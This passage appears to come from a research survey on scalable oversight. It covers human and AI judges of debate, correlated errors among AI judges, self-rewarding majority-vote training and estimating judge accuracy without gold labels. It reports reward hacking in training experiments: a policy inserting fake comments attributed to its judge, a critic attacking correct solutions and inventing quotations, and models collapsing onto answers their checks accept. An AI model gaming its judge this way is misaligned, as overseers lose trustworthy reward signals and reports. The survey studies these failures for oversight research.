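People seem to benefit from debate too, though by less than a training signal would need. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated a pair of statements, one true and one false. By design, about half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same, at 48.8% compared with 51.3%. When groups of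 judges took a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

An accuracy of 57.6% is still not far above guessing. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was far from statistically significant. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. In groups of copies of one model, judges in a minority gave up correct answers more often than incorrect ones, so the correct side does not always have the advantage in an argument.

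### Training debaters to win

These results do not show whether debate still helps once debaters are trained to win. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to debate questions about long texts. AI judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning, but their accuracy had no such relationship with the skill of a lone consultant trained to persuade them. Debate depends on this link between winning and accuracy, though the study shows it for only one task, in which the judge can settle disputes by looking at quotations.

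The best evidence on training comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a policy based on Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The policy wrote a solution as Alice and criticised it as Bob. The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the share against. The researchers used the true answers only to measure progress.

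Alice's accuracy peaked at 72.6% when the judge saw only her solution and at 74.7% when it also saw the critique. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on true answers. The difference was larger after the peak. Without a critic, Alice learned to add fake comments attributed to the judge or Bob, and they appeared in about 90% of her solutions by the time training was 30% complete. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With a critic, her accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters most on tasks without gold labels, where nobody can tell when to stop training.

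However, Bob also learned to mislead the judge. Even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, he learned to attack nearly all of them. In early experiments he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. The researchers had to limit his critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which may also prevent him from explaining subtle mistakes. They think debaters will exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

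In a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that Bob does not have to be honest, because users only ever see Alice's first answer. They compare him to a defence lawyer who argues the case whatever the truth. The judge's verdicts don't have to be accurate, as long as they favour correct solutions over wrong ones. Suppose that after Bob's attacks, the judge accepts 40% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. Many verdicts are wrong, but J is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so Alice still does better by being right. If Bob can win whatever Alice writes, J is 0 and she has nothing to learn from. This could explain why accuracy collapsed in the runs without word limits. It could also explain a result from Wells and colleagues (2026), discussed by Kenton and colleagues, in which the policy became more accurate even as its critic fooled the judge with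 false objections.

It is unclear whether the critic needs training. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating 50 solutions to each of 28 problems and 50 critiques of each solution, then selecting those that did best with a weaker judge. On programming problems and formal proofs, selecting solutions by the judge's score without a critic lowered accuracy. Adding a critic counteracted this, but choosing the most effective critiques instead of typical ones made almost no difference. But in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary experiments, a critic that did not train alongside Alice did no better than no critic. Arcadia Alignment suggests that its selection may have been too mild to show the benefit of training the critic. Reinforcement learning can also teach a policy tricks that work on every problem, and a fixed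 critic may be unable to counter them.

These gains come mainly from a solution and one critique. UK AISI wrote of the 2024 experiments that positive results beyond a minimal exchange of two turns "have proven difficult to demonstrate even in frontier models". Results from 2026 only partly change this. Elasky and colleagues found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, a rebuttal helped with programming and visual logic but lowered accuracy on formal proofs. Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal helped only when they weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length. Even then, both debaters relied on capital letters, and one of them, Bob, invented quotations. In the complexity analogy, a solution and one critique reach only Σ₂P. In theory, debate's much greater power comes from long exchanges, which experiments have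 not yet shown to work reliably.

### Using debate to improve weak labels

*Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses debates between strong models to improve a weak model's labels, then trains a strong model on those labels. It reports better results than training on weak labels alone.

More accurate labels may not make a better student, because debate can change which errors the labels contain. Suppose a weak model labels 80% of answers correctly and makes its mistakes at random. After watching debates, it labels 90% correctly, but its remaining mistakes are all on answers whose defenders cited an impressive but irrelevant theorem. A student can average out the random mistakes, but it can learn from the labels made after debate that citing such a theorem makes an answer correct, and stay at 90%. An experiment that combines the two methods should therefore compare the weak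 model's errors before and after debate, and test whether the student repeats those that remain.

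## AI judges and the errors they share

Most AI judges work without a debate. A developer gives a language model a question, an answer and instructions for assessing the answer, and the model writes out some reasoning and then a verdict. Developers may count these verdicts to score another model on a benchmark. They may also have the judge compare or score several responses to a prompt to produce preference labels for training. The preferences in the UltraFeedback dataset, for example, come from GPT-4's scores. In reinforcement learning, developers can use the verdict itself as the reward. The policy can learn from wrong verdicts used in training, whereas a wrong verdict on a benchmark distorts only one score.

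### What agreement with people measures

Researchers usually evaluate a judge by how often it agrees with people on ordinary answers. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 2,000 answers to reasoning problems. Half of the answers were correct, and at least two people had checked each one. The best judge, gpt-oss-120b, agreed with the human labels 95.9% of the time, and GPT-4o agreed 93.2%.

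In this test, the judges could see the correct answer, so they only had to decide whether two answers matched. This kind of judging is useful when the correct answer is known, but people most need a judge when it isn't. When Yan and colleagues retested twelve judges without the correct answer, all but the smallest lost between 5 and 19 percentage points of accuracy. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 78.9%.

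Ordinary answers are also easy to judge. The researchers collected 1,000 harder cases, on which five leading judges had split three to two. GPT-4o, which was not one of the five, judged only 72.6% of them correctly, even when given the correct answer. Since 709 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, a judge that rejected everything would have scored 70.9%. The best judges reached 87.9%.

An agreement rate also cannot show whether a judge's errors are random, whether other judges make the same ones, or whether a policy could learn to cause them.

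### Judges that favour similar models

Language models tend to favour their own answers, so some leaderboards leave the judge out of the ranking. This may not be enough, because a judge can also favour other models that make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure of this similarity called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA):

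CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

On multiple-choice questions, the observed agreement is the probability that two models pick the same option if each picks according to the probabilities it assigns. The expected agreement is what two models with the same accuracies as this pair would reach if they were right independently of each other and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A CAPA of 0 means the two models agree as often as independent ones would.

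Suppose two models each get 70% of four-option questions right. If they were independent, both would be right on 49% of questions and both would pick the same wrong option on 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 3%, so the expected agreement is 52%. If they actually agree on 76%, their CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges assess the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. They measured how similar each model was to each judge using multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% on the multiple-choice versions and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51%.

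Part of the correlation arises because accurate models deserve high scores and also resemble accurate judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained, depending on the judge. These correlations don't establish that similarity causes higher scores, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its abilities. But similarity could plausibly raise scores through shared mistakes. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found that judges without a reference answer tend to solve the problem themselves and compare results, so a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is assessing will find that the answers match.

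Goel and colleagues also compared 130 language models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They grouped models by accuracy and measured how similar each model was to those from other developers in its group. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the result does not show whether the trend has continued. If it has, a more capable judge would make fewer errors, but they would be more likely to match those of the model it judges.

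### Different knowledge in weak-to-strong training

Similarity also matters for weak-to-strong generalisation, because a supervisor can teach a student only what the student does not already know. Goel and colleagues trained three strong models on labels from four weak ones, across 15 language tasks. The less similar the supervisor and the untrained student were, the more the student's accuracy improved (the correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85). The correlation weakened to −0.35 once they controlled for the difference in accuracy between the two models, so similarity still predicts some of the improvement, but much less.

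Goel and colleagues then looked at test questions on which the weak supervisor disagreed with a strong model trained on gold labels. Where only the gold-trained model was right, the student was right 71.9% of the time, which fits the idea that weak labels bring out knowledge the strong model already has. Where only the supervisor was right, the student was right 42.2% of the time. They conclude that the student must have learned these answers from the supervisor. But two training runs of the same model can differ on borderline questions, so a second gold-trained model might get some of these questions right without the supervisor.

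If supervisors do pass on knowledge of their own, a student could in principle outscore a gold-trained strong model. On average, the supervisors scored 79.2%, the students 82.5% and the gold-trained models 86.3%, which gives a performance gap recovered (PGR) of about 0.46. A model that answered correctly whenever either the supervisor or the gold-trained model did would score 89.2%. With that score as the ceiling, the students closed only a third of the gap.

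### Nine judges with two effective votes

Developers often combine several judges, hoping that each will correct the others' mistakes. How far this works depends on how often the judges are wrong about the same answers. Suppose n judges have equally variable errors and every pair of judges has the same correlation. The variance of their average error is then (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) / n times that of a single judge. With independent judges, it would be 1 / n times. The number of independent judges that would give the same variance is therefore

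effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kohli recorded a 1 for each item a judge got wrong and a 0 for each item it got right. The correlation in the formula is the average correlation between two judges' lists, over all 36 pairs. It measures shared errors rather than agreement. If two judges are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on about 90% of items, but their correlation is 0.

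On RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is known to be better, the correlation was 0.44. The nine judges therefore had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 1.99 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1 / 0.44, or about 2.3. The other three tasks concerned relations between sentences, and their gold labels were the majority votes of 100 people.

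| Task | Correlation | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Simulated independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence implies another (MNLI) | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| The same task with other sentences (SNLI) | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Which of two explanations fits (AlphaNLI) | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Which response is better (RewardBench) | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

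The last column comes from simulations in which each judge kept its own error rates but voted independently. On MNLI, the simulation also let judges err more often on items that divided people, but this explained only 6.8% of the shortfall. Unanimous verdicts on that task were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli chose many items on which people disagreed. That explanation is less likely for RewardBench, where the correlation was highest.

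The obvious remedies did little to reduce the shared errors. Rewording the prompt left the correlation almost unchanged, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised it to 0.46. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or by an estimate of its error rates, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Judges from different developers shared nearly as many errors as judges from the same developer, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found somewhat more independence among ten open-weight judges, which had 3.51 effective votes. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed still did not eliminate their shared errors.

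A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) used AI judges to check labels for online shopping data. Its 21 combinations of model and prompt had only about 2.6 effective votes, but together they outperformed every individual judge. The errors of judges from the same model family had a correlation of 0.53, versus 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

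A panel can help even when it has few effective votes. Suppose nine judges are all wrong about the same 10% of answers, and each also errs independently on 10% of the rest. Each judge is wrong 19% of the time, and the correlation between their errors is 0.47, which gives 1.9 effective votes. A majority vote is wrong about 10.1% of the time, so the panel removes nearly all of the independent errors but none of the shared ones. Adding judges would not bring the error rate below 10%. If the judges also differ in quality, weaker ones can outvote the best, which may be why Kohli's panel did worse than its best member on three of the four tasks. However, identifying the best judge requires gold labels.

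For training, shared errors are more worrying than individual ones. As with averaged reward models, any mistake the whole panel makes consistently stays in the reward, and the policy may learn to exploit it.

### Wrong answers from stronger models

A judge's accuracy also depends on which model wrote the answers. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models solve problems and judge one another's solutions without reference answers. When Qwen2.5-72B judged mathematics, it rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the judges rejected a smaller share of wrong solutions when the solutions came from stronger models, in all three subject areas, though shared errors within the Qwen family might explain part of the drop for Qwen2.5-72B. The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the stronger and weaker models' errors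 came from the same set of problems.

The stronger models' mistakes were harder to see. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong ones tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. Zhou and colleagues used a separate AI judge to confirm that surface errors became rarer as models improved.

This change makes the judge much less useful as a source of reward. Suppose it accepts 95% of correct solutions from both models. Then J, the rate at which correct solutions earn a reward minus the rate at which wrong ones do, is 0.95 − 0.32 = 0.63 for the weaker model and 0.95 − 0.83 = 0.12 for the stronger one. The judge would give the stronger model about a fifth as much information about which of its solutions are right.

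A better judge helps least when the solutions come from strong models or the problems are hard. GPT-4o's advantage as a judge over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B narrowed on strong models' solutions, because both missed most errors. On hard problems, more capable judges were hardly more accurate than weaker ones, partly because the more capable judges failed to solve the problems themselves. In the hardest quarter of problems, when judges rejected a correct solution, they had made a mistake in their own working 39.1% of the time.

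These results compare different models, not one policy at different stages of its training. A judge could plausibly also become less reliable as the policy it trains improves, but Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has measured this directly for exploitable errors. Some judges also approve answers with no content.

Yan and colleagues tested how a judge's accuracy affects training. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with several verifiers that could see the reference answers. Two of the AI judges, which were 92.0% and 94.8% accurate on the ordinary cases, produced clear improvements. According to Gupta and Joshi, judges that were 81% accurate or less left the policy worse than when it started. One policy and a handful of verifiers are too few to establish a threshold between 81% and 92%.

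The harm done by the 81% judge would be surprising if its errors were random. The test had equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, so 81.1% accuracy means a J of about 0.62, which should slow learning but not reverse it. Either the judge was much less accurate on this policy's answers than on the test, or its errors followed a pattern that the policy learned. The accuracy figure is consistent with both explanations.

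### A model as its own judge

The most extreme case of shared error is a model that judges itself. In majority-vote training, the model answers each question several times, and its most common answer is treated as correct. Answers that match it get a reward of 1, and all others get 0. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) explains that this training can improve the model because its most common answer is right more often than a single attempt.

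Gupta and Joshi report that at the start of one such run, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose a model answers a question 16 times. Four attempts give the same wrong answer, two give the right answer and the other ten give ten different wrong answers. The majority answer is wrong, but those ten attempts correctly earn nothing, so 10 of the 16 rewards are right. The 92% figure overstates how good the rewards are, because on a question like this the only answer rewarded is a wrong one. As training makes that answer more common, the rewards become less accurate, and once all 16 attempts give it, every reward is wrong.

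He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse what happens when a model is rewarded for giving its own most common answer. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy for one round of rewards multiplies the odds of that answer by e^(1/β). If the model gives the answer 40% of the time and β is 1, the share rises to 64% after one full round, 83% after two and 93% after three. Actual training moves in the same direction but only part of the way in each round. As long as the most common answer stays the same, the model becomes more certain of it, whether or not it is true.

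In an experiment by He and colleagues, a small Qwen model was trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, rewarding the majority answer worked as well as rewarding the true answer, or better. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy on other tests fell. Tuning the settings only delayed the collapse, which came after about 1,000 updates at the latest. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found sharp declines in three Qwen models trained on another set of problems. Rahman and colleagues describe a collapsed model that correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also gave 0 for the maximum speed of a wheel. It earned the full reward because all of its attempts agreed.

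Collapse depends on the number of training problems. Over 600 updates, He and colleagues' model stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. They suggest that with few problems, the model can become certain of each answer separately without changing much else. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) offers a more specific explanation. A change that affects all answers in the same way, such as a preference for one number, gains reward from every problem at once, while a change specific to one problem gains reward only from that problem. Adding problems therefore strengthens the pull towards a shared answer like 0. In the paper's experiments, removing this shared direction of change prevented collapse, and adding it back made the model collapse again.

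Training on a small set of problems can improve a model even when the majority votes are wrong. He and colleagues chose 32 problems for which the model's majority answer was almost always incorrect, and the model still improved on two other tests. Its increased certainty seems to carry over to other problems, where its favoured answer may be right. This resembles the gains from random rewards, which also strengthened existing habits without indicating which answers were correct. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), it is still unsettled when training without labels works.

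Average accuracy can also hide damage. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which three models, taken together, lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and newly learned to solve only 0.7%, while their average accuracy stayed flat or rose. This can happen when a model becomes more consistent on the problems it can still solve.

A little outside verification helps considerably. Gupta and Joshi review a method that rewards the majority answer only if Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, accepts a proof of it. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for training on true answers. The method in *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead obtains true answers for a small share of the problems. True answers for 20% of problems prevented collapse when the method selected those problems, but not when it picked them at random.

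Even a model's own checks can help train it when checking is much easier than solving. He and colleagues used a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, which is hard to solve but takes only simple arithmetic to check. After about 200 updates the model's checks became less accurate, apparently because it was learning to produce wrong answers that they accepted, but they then recovered and its true performance kept rising. A version of the model that was better at following instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80%.

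The outside check can help without being very accurate. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, 25% to 39% of the answers that a tool-based verifier approved were right. Giving approved answers more weight in the vote still beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, although discarding the answers the verifier rejected made results worse. If 10% of a model's answers to a hard question are right, an approved answer with a 30% chance of being right is three times as likely to be correct as an average one, so it deserves extra weight even though the verifier is too unreliable to decide alone.

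## What can be known without labels of the target

Li and Cai prove that, without gold labels, a developer cannot in general tell whether training on a cheap signal helps. This holds even if the developer has several supervisors label unlimited examples, trains a student on each set of labels, and records every disagreement. A check that didn't need gold labels would be valuable because unlabelled examples cost almost nothing.

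### Two targets behind the same labels

The example uses three features of an input, u, z and v. Each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others. The supervisor's label is 2u + z + v. The student can represent u and z but not v, so with unlimited examples it learns 2u + z, as in the earlier subspace calculation. The target is either u/2 + v or −(u/2 + v).

Since the features are independent and average zero, the mean squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients in the difference from the target.

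| Target | Supervisor − target | Supervisor's squared error | Student − target | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u/2 + v | 1.5u + z | 3.25 | 1.5u + z − v | 4.25 |
| −u/2 − v | 2.5u + z + 2v | 11.25 | 2.5u + z + v | 8.25 |

If the target is u/2 + v, the supervisor is right about v and the student loses that information, so training raises the error by 1. If the target is its negative, the supervisor has the wrong sign on v and the student ignores v, so training lowers the error by 3. The inputs, the labels and the student's outputs are identical in both cases. Any procedure that uses only these to decide whether training helps will be wrong at least half the time for one of the two targets.

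The misfit does not help distinguish the two cases either. It is 1 for both targets, because the student's output differs from the label by v. Charikar and colleagues' theorem would guarantee a gain of at least 1 if the student could represent the target, but both targets contain v, which the student cannot represent.

Expanding the squares shows exactly what is missing:

gain = average of supervisor² − average of student² − 2 × average of [target × (supervisor − student)]

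In the example this is 6 − 5 − 2 × 1 = −1 for the first target and 6 − 5 + 2 × 1 = 3 for the other. The first two averages need only unlabelled data. The last depends on the target, but only through one number, which measures how far the target agrees with the part of the labels that the student did not learn.

Choosing between supervisors requires different information. Suppose another supervisor gives the label −2u + z − v, and the developer trains the student on a weighted average of the two sets of labels. The original supervisor's best weight is 5/8 if the target is u/2 + v and 3/8 if it is −u/2 − v. If the developer doesn't know which is the target, equal weights are the safest choice. They give a squared error of 2.25 in either case, compared with 2 for the best weights.

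Suppose the developer knows that the student can represent the target, which is either u/2 or −u/2. The gain from each supervisor is then 1 for both targets, but the best weights are still 5/8 for one and 3/8 for the other. A developer can therefore be sure the student will outperform its supervisors without knowing how much to trust each one.

Any set of labels is consistent with any target if the errors can be anything, so the labels alone cannot identify the target. Li and Cai call this elementary. Their contribution is to show which facts about the target matter for each decision, and that there are few of them.

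### Knowing how the supervisor learned

Knowing how the supervisor was trained can supply some of the missing information. Suppose the target is a × u + b × v, and the supervisor fitted it by least squares with a single feature, u + v. Its label is (a + b)/2 × (u + v), which determines a + b but not a − b. A student that can represent only u learns (a + b)/2 × u.

If a + b is 2, the target could be 2u, which gives the supervisor a squared error of 2 and the student a squared error of 1. The target could also be 2v, which gives the supervisor the same error but the student an error of 5. Knowing the training rule therefore rules out many targets, but not enough to determine whether the student improves.

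Li and Cai show that, for linear training rules like this one, the gain can be calculated without gold labels if and only if the student's output has no component in the directions that the supervisors' training leaves hidden, such as u − v here. Students trained by different supervisors can be compared without gold labels as long as they all have the same component in those directions.

When a single supervisor is fitted by least squares, the developer can calculate the gain with certainty if the student has no hidden component, but the gain is then zero or negative. Such a student can only produce a function that the supervisor could have fitted, and the least-squares fit is already the best of those functions.

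Label-free prediction nevertheless works in some experiments. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a weak and a strong model that each fit a linear function to their own fixed internal representations. The weak model learns from true labels, and its errors come from the part of the target that its main features cannot express. The student copies whatever part of those errors its own main features can express. Their theorem puts the average squared difference between this student and a gold-trained strong model at approximately

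‖P_s (I − P_w) y‖² / n

Here y lists the true labels of n examples, and P_w and P_s are roughly projections onto what the weak and strong models can express. To remove y from the formula, Xue and colleagues assume the worst possible labels of the same average size. This leaves the norm of P_s (I − P_w), which is the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch any list of labels. Calculating the norm requires only the two models' representations of unlabelled inputs.

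In a toy example, the weak model's only useful feature mixes the target with noise, and its label is 0.6 × target + 0.49 × noise. Its squared error is 0.4² + 0.49² = 0.4. The student's main feature is the target itself, so on new inputs it predicts 0.6 × target and has an error of 0.16. The student can fit the noisy training labels perfectly and still have this error, because it fits the noise with minor features that hardly affect its predictions on new inputs. The worst-case bound on the student's error is 0.4, the same as the weak model's error, but a tighter version of the bound gives 0.16.

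Xue and colleagues tested the norm by keeping the strong model fixed and varying the weak one. They used 150 small transformers to supervise predictions of molecular properties, 22 embedding models to supervise moral judgements, and 28 language models to supervise Qwen-7B on science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension. In all three settings, there was a strong rank correlation between a smaller norm and a lower student error. Among the smaller language models, the norm predicted student error well even though model size predicted it poorly.

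These results are compatible with the impossibility result because the assumptions supply information about the target:

- The weak model has learned from true labels of the same task. The norm depends on its representations and not on its labels, so a model with the same representations that had learned to reject every long answer would get the same score.
- The strong model would be nearly perfect if trained on gold labels. Otherwise the student can be close to the gold-trained model and still be wrong.
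- The task and the strong model stay the same. The norm can then rank supervisors, but it does not say whether a student will beat its supervisor.

The calculation also requires a cut-off for which features count as main ones and a value for the effective regularisation, and the theory doesn't specify either for a real model. The first assumption is the most doubtful for human supervisors, because their errors include biases as well as gaps in what they can express.

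Other label-free measures have been less successful. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) used a critic's own scores to try to predict when adding two of those scores together would make the critic worse at picking the best of several candidates. With seven experimental conditions using school maths problems added to the original 32, two of the three statistics predicted worse than a constant guess. This rules out only those statistics, as the paper notes.

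### Accuracy inferred from agreement

When there are several judges, an older method can estimate their accuracy without gold labels. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* to estimate how often observers made mistakes in patient records when nobody knew the patient's true response. The method usually starts from a majority vote, then alternates between two steps. It treats the current best guess as the truth to estimate each observer's error rates, then improves the guess by giving more weight to the observers who seem more reliable.

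Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, show why agreement can carry this information. Write each verdict as +1 or −1, and let π be a judge's accuracy, averaged over items whose true answer is +1 and items whose true answer is −1. If judges err independently once the true answer is fixed, then for any two of them

covariance of their verdicts = (2π₁ − 1) × (2π₂ − 1) × (1 − b²)

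where b is the share of items whose true answer is +1 minus the share whose true answer is −1.

Suppose half of the answers are correct, so b is 0, and each judge errs equally often on correct and wrong answers. Judges A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Each covariance is twice the agreement rate minus 1, which gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For judge A,

(2π − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

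so 2π − 1 is 0.8 and A is 90% accurate. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C.

This calculation makes three assumptions. The first is that b is known, because without it the covariances give only the judges' relative accuracy. The second is that most judges do better than chance, because judges who are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would also agree at exactly these rates. The third is that the judges' errors are independent.

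The last assumption is the least likely to hold for AI judges. Suppose all three respond to whether an answer looks well organised, which matches whether it is correct only 60% of the time. If A, B and C detect good organisation with 90%, 80% and 70% accuracy, their agreement rates are again 74%, 66% and 62%. But A is right about correctness only 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the time, B 56% and C 54%. The method has correctly measured how well the judges detect the property they all respond to, but we can't tell from their verdicts alone whether that property is correctness.

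When only a small group of judges shares a false target, its members' covariances with the other judges have a different pattern, and Parisi and colleagues show that their method can then limit the group's influence. This requires enough judges outside the group, which the best current models may not provide. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were 91% to 93% accurate on response pairs, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

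*CARE* (2026) drops the independence assumption and models hidden factors, such as verbosity, that influence all the judges at once. This is more realistic, but the verdicts alone aren't enough to tell which hidden factor is quality and which is verbosity, so identifying them requires a different assumption.

Even if the judges' errors are independent, their accuracy does not determine how useful they are to a student. According to Li and Cai, a student would need each supervisor's error to be uncorrelated with what the student learns from every other supervisor. Independence among the supervisors' errors does not guarantee this. With at least three supervisors, the condition determines everything needed to choose their weights except one common scale factor, which can only be estimated with gold labels. Whether the student will outperform its supervisors remains unknown.

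### Quality and length

Comparisons between responses raise a similar problem. Judges often prefer longer answers, so a natural correction is to add a length term to the Bradley-Terry model and estimate quality and length bias together:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(quality of A − quality of B + c × (length of A − length of B))

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that comparisons cannot separate an answer's quality from a judge's bonus for length. Suppose a long answer beats a short one as often as a score gap of 1 point would predict. The long answer may be 1 point better, or the two may be equally good and the judge may add 1 point for length. The same trade-off can be made for every answer at once, so every size of length bonus fits any set of comparisons equally well. On 48 sets of real verdicts, the fit was the same for every size of bonus, and using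 26 times as many comparisons did not change this.

Software will still report a corrected ranking, because the usual statistical methods assume in advance that quality and length are unrelated. When Xu and colleagues made that true by design, the correction helped a lot. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, it raised the share of the five best answers (out of 30) that were identified from 50% to 82%. On two existing datasets it made the ranking worse, which they attribute to better answers tending to be longer in those datasets. The correction began to do harm when the correlation between quality and length reached a threshold that ranged from 0.22 to 0.60, depending on the setting.

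A developer who controls how the answers are written can measure a judge's length bias without gold labels. The developer shows the judge the same content in a short and a long version. If the extra words add nothing of value, only length changes and quality stays fixed, so the difference in verdicts measures the bias. Preference for whichever answer comes first is also easy to measure, because showing the same pair in both orders changes position without changing quality.

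### How many gold labels are enough

The missing quantities in Li and Cai's analysis are averages, so a random sample of gold labels can estimate them. In the two-target example, the sign of the gain depends on the average of target × v. This product is always 0.5 or 1.5 if the target is u/2 + v, and always −0.5 or −1.5 if the target is the negative of that. One accurate gold label is therefore enough to determine the sign of the gain.

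Real gold labels are noisy and there can be more than two possible targets, so the number of labels needed depends on the decision. For deciding whether training helps, the number grows with the square of the noise-to-margin ratio, where the margin reflects how far the gain is from zero. Halving the margin therefore quadruples the number of labels needed. Testing more supervisors takes few extra labels if the tests all address the same question. In Li and Cai's simulations, going from 2 to 256 duplicate questions kept the number of labels needed at about 100 to 110, while the same increase in unrelated questions raised it from 175 to 749.

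For choosing the supervisors' weights, the expected excess error is at most

(mean square of the gold labels) × (number of unresolved directions) / (number of gold labels)

With m supervisors there are at most m − 1 unresolved directions, however large the student's representation is. For nine supervisors, gold labels of +1 or −1, and 400 examples, the bound is 1 × 8 / 400 = 0.02. Knowing how the supervisors learned can further reduce the number of directions. But a random sample of gold labels can still miss rare cases, such as the invented citations.

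These results all assume squared error and a linear student, so they apply to fine-tuning a whole language model only where a linear approximation holds. The experiments are also synthetic. In one constructed set of supervisors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.34 when the supervisors' errors had a strong pattern and 0.70 when they did not. Li and Cai do not establish how much accuracy and value to the student differ in practice. The impossibility result is less affected by these restrictions, since a method that worked for every kind of student would have to work for linear ones too.

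### Correcting many cheap labels with a few gold ones

When the goal is to estimate an average, such as the share of a model's answers that are correct, there is a simple way to combine the two kinds of label. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, measure the cheap signal's bias on a small labelled sample and subtract it:

estimate = average cheap score on the unlabelled sample − average of (cheap score − gold label) on the labelled sample

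Suppose an AI judge accepts 80% of 10,000 answers. Experts check another 200 answers and accept 138, while the judge accepts 156 of them. The judge wrongly accepts 22 and wrongly rejects 4, so its bias is 18 / 200, or 9 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 80% − 9% = 71%.

| Method | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 80% | ±0.8 points, but around a biased value |
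| 200 gold labels alone | 69% | ±6.4 points |
| Both, with the correction | 71% | ±4.9 points |

The width of the interval depends on the variance of the judge's scores divided by 10,000 plus the variance of the judge's errors divided by 200. The second term is much larger, so more judge scores would barely narrow the interval. Matching this precision with gold labels alone would take about 340 of them.

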